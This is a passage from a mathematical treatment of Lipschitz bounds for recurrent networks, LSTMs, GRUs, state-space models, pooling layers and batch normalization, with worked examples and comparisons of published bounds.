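Compare two runs of the network, and write Δ for the difference between them. The sum and composition rules give, for one step,

‖Δh_t‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖Δh_{t−1}‖ + ‖U‖ ‖Δx_t‖.

Suppose first that only the initial state differs. Each step multiplies the difference by at most ‖W‖, so after T steps the factor is ‖W‖^T. Now suppose that the initial states agree and every input changes by at most δ. The change at the last step contributes ‖U‖δ, the one before it ‖U‖‖W‖δ, and so on back to the first, so

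‖Δh_T‖ ≤ ‖U‖ (1 + ‖W‖ + … + ‖W‖^{T−1}) δ.

If ‖W‖ is below 1, this geometric sum stays below 1/(1 − ‖W‖) for any T. The table gives the bounds for T = 100 and ‖U‖ = 1. In the last two rows, the size of a change to a sequence is the square root of the sum of squares over all steps.

| What changes | What we measure | Bound | ‖W‖ = 0.9 | ‖W‖ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Last state | ‖W‖^T | 0.00003 | 13,781 |
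| First input | Last state | ‖U‖‖W‖^{T−1} | 0.00003 | 12,528 |
| Last input | Last state | ‖U‖ | 1 | 1 |
| Every input, each by at most δ | Last state | ‖U‖ Σ‖W‖^k | 10.0 | 137,796 |
| All inputs together | Last state | ‖U‖ √(Σ‖W‖^{2k}) | 2.29 | 30,072 |
| All inputs together | All states together | ‖U‖ Σ‖W‖^k | 10.0 | 137,796 |

The sums run from k = 0 to T − 1. The fifth row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the last row, the changes in the states are at most a sum of delayed copies of the changes in the inputs, where the copy delayed by k steps is scaled by ‖U‖‖W‖^k. By the triangle inequality, the bound is the sum of these scale factors.

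It's easy to quote the wrong row because the fourth and fifth can give different bounds for the same perturbation. If ‖W‖ = 0.9 and each of 100 inputs changes by δ, the fourth row gives a bound of 10δ. The fifth uses the length of the combined change, which is also 10δ, and gives 22.9δ.

The large figures can be exact. In a network with a single tanh unit, W = 1.1 and U = 1, an all-zero input keeps the state at 0, where tanh has slope 1, so the derivative of the last state with respect to the input k steps earlier is exactly 1.1^k. The constant of 137,796 is therefore exact, but only for tiny input changes. A tanh state lies between −1 and 1, so the states of two runs never differ by more than 2, and for δ above about 0.000015 the Lipschitz bound is weaker than that trivial limit.

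A deep residual network can offset its depth with smaller branch constants, but a recurrent network applies the same W at every step, so a bound that is useful for every sequence length generally requires the update to be a contraction in the state. Contraction limits the network's memory of earlier inputs. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, proved that if each step shrinks state differences by a factor λ below 1, then for large enough k the network gives almost the same output from a zero state and the last k inputs as it would from the full sequence. If the inputs can move the state by at most 1 per step, keeping the state error within 0.01 requires k = 66 for λ = 0.9 and k = 917 for λ = 0.99.

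The unrolled bound can be loose for the same reasons as any product of norms. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) therefore treat all the steps as one problem in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*. They write the limits on each activation's slope as quadratic inequalities, one for every neuron at every step, and search for the smallest L they can prove from these inequalities. This search is a semidefinite program, so solvers can find its global optimum. L bounds the change in only the last output, relative to the size of a joint change in the initial state and all inputs.

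The method was tested on 100 small networks that predict water levels in three simulated tanks, after training had pushed ‖W‖ below 1. For one step, the bound was less than 1% above the steepest change that gradient ascent could find. For long sequences of up to 100 steps, it was about 30% above. Random sampling would have made the bound look much looser, because even ten million random pairs missed the steepest changes, and missed them by more as sequences grew longer. The constant was largest for short sequences, where the initial state still matters, so a controller that often restarts its network must account for errors in that state.

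### One matrix, many steps, and the choice of norm

In a linear recurrent network, where φ is the identity, the factor for the initial state is exactly ‖W^T‖. The bound ‖W‖^T can be far larger. Consider the matrix

W = (0.5, 2; 0, 0.5),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its spectral norm is 2.12, so ‖W‖^100 is about 4 × 10³². But W^T equals 0.5^T times the matrix (1, 4T; 0, 1), and for T = 100 its norm is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. A change in the second coordinate spills over into the first and grows briefly, and then both fade.

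A different norm removes most of this gap. Give the second coordinate ten times the weight of the first, so that the length of v is ‖Dv‖₂ with D = diag(1, 10). The norm of W is now the spectral norm of

DWD⁻¹ = (0.5, 0.2; 0, 0.5),

which is 0.61, so W is a contraction. To return to Euclidean distances, note that the weighted length of a vector is at least its Euclidean length and at most ten times that. The factor after T steps is therefore at most 10 × 0.61^T, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ for T = 100.

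The conversion multiplies the bound by 10 only once, regardless of the number of steps. One conversion is enough because every step uses the same W. In a network whose layers have different matrices, a weighting that suits one layer may be bad for the next, and switching between weightings can multiply the bound by another factor at every layer.

A diagonal weighting D that makes W a contraction also makes the whole update a contraction, including the activation. At any input, the activation's Jacobian is a diagonal matrix S of slopes between 0 and 1. Diagonal matrices commute, so D(SW)D⁻¹ = S(DWD⁻¹), and multiplying by S can't increase the norm. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) point out in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* that researchers had already used the existence of such a D as a test for echo state networks, which have fixed random recurrent weights and a trained output layer.

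It's tempting to use the spectral radius of W instead, meaning its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If it is below 1, then W^T tends to zero and some norm makes W a contraction. But that norm may mix the coordinates, and an activation can increase distances in it. Take

W = (2, −4; 1, −2).

Both eigenvalues are 0 and W² = 0, so after two steps the linear network's state no longer depends on its initial state. With ReLU and inputs that contribute Ux_t = (−1, −2) at every step, the state (1, 0) gives (1, −1) before the activation and (1, 0) after it, so it does not change. The nearby state (1 + ε, 0) becomes (1 + 2ε, 0). The gap doubles at every step while it is small, because ReLU sets the second coordinate to zero, and that coordinate would otherwise have cancelled the growth in the first. A gap of one millionth grows to about a thousandth in ten steps. Tanh allows the same growth if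 the inputs push the second coordinate into the flat part of the curve.

A safe version of the eigenvalue test replaces every entry of W by its absolute value and computes the spectral radius of the result. If it is below 1, a suitably weighted maximum norm makes the update a contraction for all slopes between 0 and 1. The first matrix passes with a spectral radius of 0.5, and the second fails with 4. The test is only sufficient, since opposite signs can produce cancellation that persists for every pattern of slopes.

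### LSTM and GRU

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a second vector, the cell state c_t, and controls it with gates. Its update is

c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ z_t,  h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t),

where ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t are sigmoids of linear functions of h_{t−1} and x_t, and the candidate z_t is a tanh of another such function. Write W_f, W_i, W_o and W_z for the matrices that multiply h_{t−1}.

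The forget gate multiplies the cell state c_{t−1}, and both can differ between two runs. A bound on the difference between their products therefore includes a term proportional to the size of c_{t−1}, which has no limit if we allow every possible state. Suppose a cell holds 1,000, W_f = 1, and the forget gate is at ½, where the sigmoid's slope is ¼. Changing h_{t−1} by 0.01 changes the gate by about 0.0025 and the cell by about 2.5, which is 250 times the change in h_{t−1}. This factor grows in proportion to the cell's value, so the one-step map has no Lipschitz constant unless the cell state is bounded, as Miller and Hardt observe.

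Over a fixed horizon, it is bounded. The gates lie between 0 and 1 and the candidate between −1 and 1, so each step adds at most 1:

|c_t| ≤ |c_{t−1}| + 1 ≤ |c_0| + t.

Substitute this into the product rule and measure everything in the maximum norm, where a matrix's norm is its largest absolute row sum. For two runs with the same inputs, step t then multiplies the difference in the pair (c, h) by at most

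1 + ‖W_z‖ + ¼(‖W_i‖ + ‖W_o‖ + (|c_0| + t − 1)‖W_f‖).

Here |c_0| is the larger of the two initial cell states. The product of these factors is finite for every T but grows faster than any exponential. If all four norms are 1 and c_0 = 0, the product is about 320,000 after ten steps and 10¹¹⁰ after a hundred.

Miller and Hardt obtain a bound for all lengths by limiting the inputs as well. With bounded inputs and weights, the forget gate never exceeds some number F below 1. Starting from zero, the cell state then satisfies |c_t| ≤ 1 + F + F² + … ≤ 1/(1 − F), and the one-step map is a contraction in the maximum norm if

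- ‖W_i‖ and ‖W_o‖ are below 1 − F,
- ‖W_z‖ is at most (1 − F)/4,
- ‖W_f‖ is below (1 − F)².

These limits are restrictive. For F = 0.8, they require row sums below 0.2 for the input and output gates, below 0.04 for the forget gate, and at most 0.05 for the candidate. The proof gives a contraction in the Euclidean norm only after several steps, and the number of steps grows logarithmically with the state's size.

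In their experiments, enforcing the conditions made no difference to an LSTM that modelled Bach chorales and little to one that labelled words in travel queries. In word-level language modelling, it raised the LSTM's perplexity (lower is better) from 95.7 to 113.2. For ordinary recurrent networks, the constraint ‖W‖ < 1 did not raise perplexity on that task (146.7 without it and 143.5 with it). These scores come from small single-layer models of 2018 and 2019, which transformers have since replaced for language.

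The unconstrained LSTMs may also have been more stable than their weights suggest. Miller and Hardt used gradient ascent to look for pairs of states that move apart on real text, and found that running the character model for about 80 steps, or the word model for 100, shrank every difference they could find. This is evidence of stability on typical text, but it isn't a certificate, because the search could have missed worse states and an attacker could supply atypical text.

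The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, avoids the unbounded cell. Its new state is an average of the old state and a tanh candidate, weighted by an update gate g:

h_t = (1 − g) ∘ h_{t−1} + g ∘ tanh(W(r ∘ h_{t−1}) + Ux_t).

If the state starts between −1 and 1, it stays there. The reset gate r multiplies the state inside the tanh, and the product rule gives the candidate a constant of at most ‖W‖(1 + ‖W_r‖/4), where W_r is the reset gate's matrix. A change in the update gate, whose matrix is W_g, shifts weight between two numbers that are at most 2 apart, which adds at most 2 × ‖W_g‖/4. The one-step constant in the maximum norm is therefore at most

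max(1, ‖W‖(1 + ‖W_r‖/4)) + ‖W_g‖/2.

With all norms equal to 1, this bound is 1.75 per step, or about 270 over ten steps. The formula never falls below 1, because an update gate near 0 copies the old state almost unchanged. Proving a contraction requires keeping that gate away from 0, which prevents the network from holding a value indefinitely.

### Designs with stability built in

One way to avoid checking a trained network is to choose a form of update that is easy to keep stable. Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the state follow a differential equation,

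dh/dt = Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b),

and approximate its solution with one numerical step per input. Despite the name, the design doesn't fix a Lipschitz constant for the network. "Lipschitz" refers to the tanh term.

Their theorem gives two sets of conditions under which every initial state converges exponentially to an equilibrium, if one exists. The more practical set requires W to be invertible and the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of A, ½(A + Aᵀ), to be below −‖W‖. This gives convergence because A shrinks the distance between two runs with the same inputs at a rate of at least a, where −a is the largest of those eigenvalues, while the tanh term can increase it at a rate of at most ‖W‖. The distance therefore decays at least as fast as e^{−(a−‖W‖)t}. By the same calculation, if the inputs differ by at most δ throughout, the states differ by at most ‖U‖δ/(a − ‖W‖). With a = 1, ‖W‖ = 0.8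 and ‖U‖ = 1, this is 5δ.

To stay near this region, Erichson and colleagues build A and W from a symmetric part, which controls growth and decay, and a skew-symmetric part, which only rotates the state. They reduce the weight of the symmetric part and subtract a multiple of the identity. However, they acknowledge that training can still move A and W out of the stable region.

The numerical step can also undo the guarantee. Without the tanh term, the matrix A = (−0.1, 1; −1, −0.1) rotates the state while slowly shrinking it, and the exact solution shrinks by about 10% per unit of time. Forward Euler with step size s replaces h by h + Ah·s. For s = 1, this update multiplies every length by 1.35, and it shrinks lengths only for s below about 0.2.

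Recurrent equilibrium networks guarantee the bound for the discrete update itself. Their state x_t follows a linear recurrence that also receives the outputs w_t of a layer of neurons:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B₁w_t + B₂u_t + b,  w_t = σ(Dw_t + C₁x_t + D₁₂u_t + b′).

Here u_t is the input. The neurons' outputs appear on both sides of the second equation, so the network must solve for an equilibrium at each step. If D has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, the network can compute the outputs one after another instead.

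Revay and colleagues measure the distance between two runs by V_t = Δx_tᵀPΔx_t, where P is a positive definite matrix, and require

V_{t+1} − V_t ≤ γ‖Δu_t‖² − ‖Δy_t‖²/γ

for the output y_t, which is a linear function of x_t, w_t and u_t. Summing over time cancels the intermediate values of V. If both runs start from the same state, then V_0 = 0 and

Σ‖Δy_t‖² ≤ γ² Σ‖Δu_t‖².

So γ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from the whole input sequence to the whole output sequence, for every sequence length. If the two initial states differ, the right-hand side gains the term γV_0. The choice of γ doesn't limit P, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer bound the effect of the initial state explicitly.

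P may mix coordinates. This was unsafe in the ReLU example above, but it's safe here because the condition on the weights also includes the limits on the activation's slopes. The condition requires a certain large matrix built from the weights, P and γ to be positive definite. Revay and colleagues generate this matrix in the form XᵀX + εI (plus known terms when γ is prescribed), which is positive definite for any X, and compute the network's weights from its blocks. Ordinary gradient descent can then change X freely, and every network it produces satisfies the bound without a check after each training step.

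The networks were tested on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet with a shaker mounted on its wing. The table shows results for the version that computes its neurons in order. The middle column gives the largest ratio of output change to input change that gradient ascent found.

| Prescribed bound γ | Largest ratio found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
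| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None, only contraction | 91.0 | 16.2% |

For γ up to 40, the bound is at most 14% above a ratio that actually occurs, so almost none of the lost accuracy comes from looseness in the bound. The task seems to require a fairly sensitive model. The constrained networks still compared well with unconstrained ones. Ordinary recurrent networks were typically about ten times as sensitive, and an LSTM had a slightly higher error than the least constrained equilibrium networks.

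### State-space models

State-space models apply the activation between layers instead of inside the recurrence. With fixed matrices, h_t = Ah_{t−1} + Bx_t is a linear system, and control theory has exact tests for its largest gain over whole sequences. *L2RU* (2025) constructs linear systems with a prescribed gain and multiplies the gains by the Lipschitz constants of the nonlinear layers between them. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, tighten this product by carrying the weighted norm of one layer over to the next, which avoids some of the slack from converting between norms described above.

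Mamba and its successors are selective: the transition depends on the current token. For one coordinate of the state, *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) gives the Mamba-1 update, which in the present notation is

h_t = e^{−aΔ_t} h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_t.

In this formula Δ_t is a positive number called the timescale, not a difference, u_t is the input to the channel, and a is a fixed positive number. The layer computes Δ_t and B_t from the token. A large timescale erases the old state, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) notes that a timescale near zero preserves the old state and discards the input.

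If two runs start from different initial states but process the same tokens, the difference between their states shrinks by the factor e^{−a(Δ₁+…+Δ_T)}, which is below 1 for any tokens. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves the related result that the maximal Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba block, its long-run exponential rate of divergence, is never positive. This rules out exponential growth but not linear growth.

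Changes to the tokens are harder to bound because they also change the transition. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) gives the derivative, in which the change in the transition multiplies the previous state, much as in an LSTM. No global Lipschitz constant holds over all tokens. Starting from a zero state, one step outputs C_tΔ_tB_tu_t, and C_t, B_t and u_t can all grow in proportion to the token, so the output can grow at least as fast as the cube of the token's size. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) accordingly outlines only a local bound. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) lets the inputs grow linearly with time, and its sensitivity bound contains the square of the limit on the inputs.

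Even with bounded tokens, the bound can grow with sequence length. Suppose every timescale shifts by at most δ. Each shift changes the state by up to aδ times its current size, and later steps erase this error only if their timescales are large enough. If the timescales can be arbitrarily close to zero, the errors from T steps can accumulate, giving a bound proportional to T. Keeping the timescales Δ_t above a fixed minimum would stop this growth but also limit memory, since *Sessa* (2026) finds that Mamba keeps distant information only across long stretches where the timescale is near zero.

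Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, remove the need for a minimum. The title suggests the main idea, which is to measure relative changes in the timescale. A small relative change η at step t alters the forgetting factor by about ηaΔ_t·e^{−aΔ_t}, so steps with tiny timescales contribute tiny errors. After the decay from later steps, the contributions add up to at most η times the largest state, because

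Σ aΔ_t e^{−a(Δ_t+…+Δ_T)} ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^{−s} ds = 1.

For any number of steps, the left side is a sum of the areas of rectangles that fit under the curve e^{−s}. Measuring relative changes also works well for Mamba's timescale, ln(1 + e^z), because the logarithm of this timescale has slope at most 1 in z.

Humphries and Midgley show that, for small changes, their bound is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible. The bound also covers the update in Mamba's released code if the timescale has an upper limit. They compared it with a bound based on additive changes, using two small models trained on one day of financial order-book data. When the timescale had fixed limits, the additive bound was tighter for at most the first eight steps. With Mamba's own formula, the guaranteed minimum timescale was as small as 10⁻²¹, and the additive bound was looser at every length. The theorem doesn't depend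 on these two small models, but they are little evidence about the size of the bound in a large language model.

Newer transitions may need a further argument. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), Mamba-2 uses one decay rate for all coordinates in a head, while Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token. Rotation preserves length, so the initial state's contribution still can't grow. But if the state barely decays and each of T changed tokens shifts the angle by δ, the shifts can add up to Tδ. Measuring the decay on a logarithmic scale doesn't prevent this unless the angle shifts also shrink as the timescale does.

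## Pooling layers

A pooling layer slides a window over its input and replaces the entries in each window with a single number, usually their maximum or average. Image classifiers use pooling to shrink the grid of features between convolutions, and many networks finish by averaging over all positions or tokens. Pooling has no trained weights, so its Lipschitz constant depends only on the kind of pooling, the window size and the stride, which is the number of positions the window moves between placements. If the stride is smaller than the window's side, neighbouring windows overlap and some inputs affect more than one output, which several published bounds ignore.

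### The maximum over one window

Let x and y be the contents of the same window for two different inputs. Suppose that x has the larger maximum and that it is at position j. Since max y is at least y_j,

max x − max y = x_j − max y ≤ x_j − y_j ≤ max_i |x_i − y_i|.

Exchanging x and y covers the other case, so the maximum of a window never changes by more than the largest change in any of its entries. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the same inequality to prove their certified radius, with the scores of the rival classes as the window. The maximum often changes by much less. For example, if the window (5, 2, 1) becomes (4, 4.5, 1), the second entry changes by 2.5, but the maximum falls by only 0.5.

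Max pooling over non-overlapping windows has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Each output changes by at most the largest change in its window, which is at most the Euclidean length of all the changes in that window. The windows share no inputs, so the squares of these lengths add up to at most the squared length of the whole input change. This shows that the constant is at most 1. It can't be smaller, because increasing a window's largest entry raises the output by the same amount. Global max pooling, which takes one maximum over the entire grid, also has constant 1.

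### Overlapping windows

Now suppose that each input lies in at most m windows, and write dᵢ for the change in input i. Adding the squares over all windows counts each dᵢ² up to m times:

Σ_windows Σ_{i in window} dᵢ² ≤ m Σᵢ dᵢ².

The Euclidean constant is therefore at most √m. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove the bound m^{1/p} for every p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the entries' absolute values). This bound is m for p = 1 and approaches 1 as p grows. In the maximum norm the constant is exactly 1 for any layout of windows, because no output can change by more than the largest change in the input, and adding the same number to every input changes every output by that number.

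*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) proves that the Euclidean bound is exact. For example, with windows of three entries and a stride of 2, the inputs (1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1) give the outputs (4, 4, 3), because the input 4 is the maximum of both the first and the second window. Raising that input by 0.1 raises two outputs by 0.1 each, so the output moves by 0.1√2. In general, each row of the Jacobian contains a single 1, in the column of that window's maximum. The columns are therefore orthogonal, and the spectral norm is the square root of the largest number of 1s in any column. The norm reaches √m when an input that lies in m windows is the maximum of all of them.

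For square windows of side w and stride s, an input lies in at most ⌈w/s⌉ placements along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. On a large enough grid, m is therefore ⌈w/s⌉². A 3×3 window has m = 2² = 4 and a constant of 2 with stride 2, or m = 3² = 9 and a constant of 3 with stride 1. Small grids can have a smaller m because fewer windows fit. For a grid of side n, Tsuzuku and colleagues account for this by replacing w in the numerator with min(w, n − w + 1). On a 4×4 grid, for example, a 3×3 window with stride 1 has only four placements, so m is 4 and the constant is 2.

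With stride 1, the worst case is common because the largest entry in the grid is the maximum of every window that contains it. Unless that entry is near the edge or tied with another, the local constant is 3. With stride 2, only about a quarter of the entries lie in four windows, so the local constant may be below the worst case.

Multiplying the constants of overlapping pooling layers can still give a loose bound. Two successive 3×3 max pooling layers with stride 1 compute the same function as a single 5×5 layer with stride 1. Each input lies in up to 25 of the 5×5 windows, so the true constant is 5, while the product of the two layers' constants is 9. For three layers, the true constant is 7 and the product is 27. The product is too large because it counts the same final output several times when an input can affect it through several intermediate outputs.

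### Average pooling

Average pooling is linear, so the change in a window's output is the average of the changes in its entries. For a window of k entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|(1/k) Σ dᵢ| ≤ (1/k) √k √(Σ dᵢ²) = (1/√k) √(Σ dᵢ²),

with equality when all the entries change by the same amount. Non-overlapping average pooling therefore has a Euclidean constant of exactly 1/√k. For 2×2 windows this is 1/2. If each input lies in up to m windows, the counting argument for max pooling gives a bound of √(m/k).

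| Window and stride | m | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3×3, stride 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 4 | 2 | at most 2/3 |
| 3×3, stride 1 | 9 | 3 | at most 1 |
| Whole 7×7 grid | 1 | 1 | 1/7 |

*Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) derives the same bound for square windows in the form ⌈w/s⌉/w. If the stride s divides the window's side w, the bound equals 1/s, and changing every input by the same amount nearly reaches it on a large grid. Otherwise the bound can be loose. For 3×3 windows with stride 2, reaching 2/3 would require changing only the inputs that lie in four windows and changing all inputs within each window equally, which is impossible.

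The exact constant in this case approaches 5/9, or about 0.56, on large grids. For a single row, multiplying the averaging matrix by its transpose gives a matrix with 3/9 on the diagonal and 1/9 next to it, because neighbouring windows share one entry. Its largest eigenvalue stays below 5/9 and approaches it as the row gets longer, so the averaging matrix's norm approaches √5/3. Averaging over a 3×3 window is the same as averaging along the rows and then along the columns, which squares this norm.

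Some layers use unequal weights. For non-overlapping windows, the exact constant is then the Euclidean length of the weight vector, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues, 2016) instead gives √k times the largest absolute weight. Both formulas give 1/√k when all the weights are 1/k, but the paper's value is larger when the weights are unequal. With weights 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the paper's formula gives 0.99 and the exact constant is 0.76.

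The mean of n tokens has Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1/√n, which is 1/14 for 196 tokens. If one of the 196 tokens changes by a vector of length δ, the mean moves by only δ/196. If every token changes by the same vector of length δ, the mean moves by δ, but the whole input change has length 14δ. An attacker who may change every token by up to δ can therefore move the mean by δ. In the maximum norm, averaging has constant 1 for every layout, since changing all inputs equally changes every average by that amount.

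A Lipschitz constant of 1 for average pooling is valid but loose. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) uses this constant for non-overlapping windows, on the grounds that the layer is a projection. A layer that wrote the average back into all k positions of the window would be an orthogonal projection, with constant 1. Average pooling keeps only one of these k equal numbers, so the Euclidean norm of its output is smaller by a factor of √k and its Lipschitz constant is 1/√k.

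The loss multiplies across layers. In a network with five 2×2 average pooling layers, using a Lipschitz constant of 1 for each instead of 1/2 makes the bound 32 times larger than it needs to be and the certified radius 32 times smaller. A trained network can offset the averaging with larger weights in later layers, and the bound then includes those weights but not the reduction they offset. *LipKernel* (2024), a method for building convolutional networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound, uses the reduction by dividing one of the matrices that determine the weights by the pooling constant. With 2×2 average pooling, this allows larger weights under the same overall bound.

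### Norm pooling and subsampling

Euclidean-norm pooling replaces each window with the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By the triangle inequality, each output changes by at most the Euclidean length of the change in its window, so the constant is 1 without overlap and √m when an entry can lie in up to m windows. The bound with overlap is exact because an entry that is the only nonzero one in m windows determines the output of all of them. Without overlap, the layer's output has the same Euclidean length as its input, which makes this pooling popular in networks built from orthogonal matrices. It is less suitable for the maximum norm, where its constant is √k, because raising all k entries of a window from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to √k. Strided subsampling keeps only every s-th entry along each axis. Its constant is 1 in both norms, however many entries it deletes, because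 a change may lie entirely in the entries it keeps. A strided convolution is an ordinary convolution followed by subsampling, so its constant is at most that of the ordinary convolution.

### How published network bounds count pooling

Gouk, Frank and colleagues and Tsuzuku and colleagues each published a network bound in 2018, and the two bounds treat pooling differently. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, by Gouk, Frank and colleagues, assigns max pooling a constant of 1 and describes common pooling operations as at worst 1-Lipschitz in every p-norm. This bound holds for average pooling over square windows, since an input can't lie in more windows than a window has entries, but it omits the factor 1/√k. For max pooling, the bound holds in the maximum norm, but in the other norms it holds only if the windows don't overlap. A 3×3 max pooling layer with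 stride 2 needs a factor of 2 in the Euclidean norm and 4 in the 1-norm.

AlexNet has three such layers, so a Euclidean product that counts each as 1 is missing a factor of 8. The product may still exceed the network's true constant, because products of norms are usually far too large, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* also gives max pooling a constant of 1 without mentioning overlap, although its formula for average pooling does account for it. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* notes that the literature sometimes overlooks overlap.

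Tsuzuku and colleagues derive the correct factors, √m for max pooling and √(m/k) for average pooling. They apply their theorem on layers made of overlapping pieces, with a constant of 1 for each maximum and 1/√k for each average. They also account for the stride when counting m, whereas earlier work on Parseval networks used the number of entries in the window. For a 3×3 window with stride 2, this reduces m from 9 to 4 and the max-pooling factor from 3 to 2.

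Tsuzuku and colleagues replaced stride-2 1×1 convolutions in a 16-layer residual network with 2×2 average pooling followed by 1×1 convolutions. This lowered the downsampling step's factor in the Lipschitz bound from 1 to 1/2. On photographs of house numbers, the median certified radius rose from about 0.03 to more than 0.08, while accuracy fell from 96% to 86%. The experiment doesn't show how much of these changes came from pooling, because the researchers also trained the new network for a radius ten times as large.

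The overlap factor still matters in current designs. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an object detector from layers with constant 1 and replaced most of its max pooling with non-overlapping norm pooling. They kept one 3×3 max pooling layer with stride 1, partly to stay close to the original detector, and correctly counted its constant as 3. They note that this only rescales the detector's overall bound. The factor doesn't affect their results, because they test the detector with attacks and don't compute certificates. In a certificate based on the product of the layers' constants, it would divide the radius by 3.

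Pooling also limits which norms a layer-by-layer bound can use. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by choosing a weighted norm for the channels at each layer. For average pooling, these norms may mix channels, because the layer applies the same linear map to every channel and mixing them before or after pooling gives the same result. For max pooling, the method allows only a separate weight for each channel, and *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) has the same restriction.

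For example, suppose two channels a and b have one window of two entries, and a changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while b changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The difference a − b stays the same at both positions, but the maximum of a rises from 0 to 1 while the maximum of b stays at 1, so the difference between the maxima changes by 1. In a norm that gives the difference between channels a large weight, max pooling can therefore increase distances by a large factor, even though the windows don't overlap. With average pooling, both averages rise by ½ and the difference between them stays the same.

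## Batch normalization

Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel of a layer so that its values have mean 0 and variance 1 across a group of examples. It then multiplies the channel by a trained scale γ and adds a trained shift β. Image classifiers have relied on it since 2015 because it makes deep networks easier to train. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch, so it is a non-affine function of the whole batch. At test time, it uses fixed averages recorded during training, so it is an affine function applied to each example separately. Most results about the Lipschitz constant of batch normalization hold for only one of these two functions.

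### Frozen statistics at test time

For channel i, with recorded mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the test-time layer computes

γᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/√(σᵢ² + ε) + βᵢ,

where ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. The Jacobian is a diagonal matrix that doesn't depend on the input, so the Lipschitz constant in every p-norm is exactly

max over i of |γᵢ|/√(σᵢ² + ε).

Tsuzuku and colleagues use this diagonal matrix, and *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* gives the same constant without ε.

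With γ = 1, a channel with variance 4 has the factor 0.5 and a channel with variance 0.01 has the factor 10. A layer with both channels has Lipschitz constant 10. A channel that never varies on the training data has variance 0 and the factor 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. This factor has no effect on ordinary inputs, but an unusual input may activate the channel, so a global bound has to include it.

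*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) gives the Lipschitz constant as the Euclidean norm of the vector of these factors. This is a valid upper bound, but the exact constant is the largest factor. For 512 channels that each have a factor of 1, the bound is 22.6 and the exact constant is 1.

Shrinking γ after each training step can keep the constant below a chosen limit. The experiments in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* did this with a moving average of the variance, because the variance of a single batch is noisy. They also limited the norms of the other layers. On CIFAR-100, a 19-layer convolutional network with batch normalization reached 64.2% accuracy without the limits and 70.2% with limits in the Euclidean norm. A wide residual network, which reached 78.3% without the limits, gained less than one point. These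 2018 results show that batch normalization can still work well when γ is restricted.

### Merging with the preceding linear layer

If a batch normalization layer directly follows a linear layer Wx + b, the two together are a single linear layer with the matrix DW, where D is the diagonal matrix of factors. Its norm is at most ‖D‖‖W‖ and often much smaller. Take

W = diag(10, 1)

and inputs whose two coordinates have variance 1. The outputs have standard deviations 10 and 1, so normalization with γ = 1 multiplies them by

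D = diag(0.1, 1).

Multiplying the separate norms, 10 and 1, gives a bound of 10. But DW is the identity matrix, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Bounds are likely to be loose in this way for trained networks, because rows of W with large weights tend to produce channels with high variance, and normalization divides those channels by the largest factors.

Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore ran power iteration on the convolution and the normalization as one map. They also used this frozen bound as a penalty during training, when the layer was using batch statistics, and found it still kept the Lipschitz constant small.

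The two layers can be merged only if no nonlinearity separates them. In a residual branch that applies normalization, ReLU and convolution twice, the second normalization directly follows a convolution and can merge with it. The first normalization follows the addition of the previous skip connection, so its factor usually has to stay separate.

### The whole batch as input

In training mode, one example's output depends on the other examples in the batch. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 2 and 3 in a batch of three. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the outputs are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the third value changes to 9, the outputs become −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40, so the second example's output changes by 0.56 even though its input is the same.

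To find the Lipschitz constant, collect the channel's n values in a vector x. Let y be x minus its mean, and let s² = ‖y‖²/n be the batch variance. The output is γy/√(s² + ε), up to the shift β. A change in y affects the numerator directly and the denominator through s², whose gradient is 2y/n. The quotient rule gives

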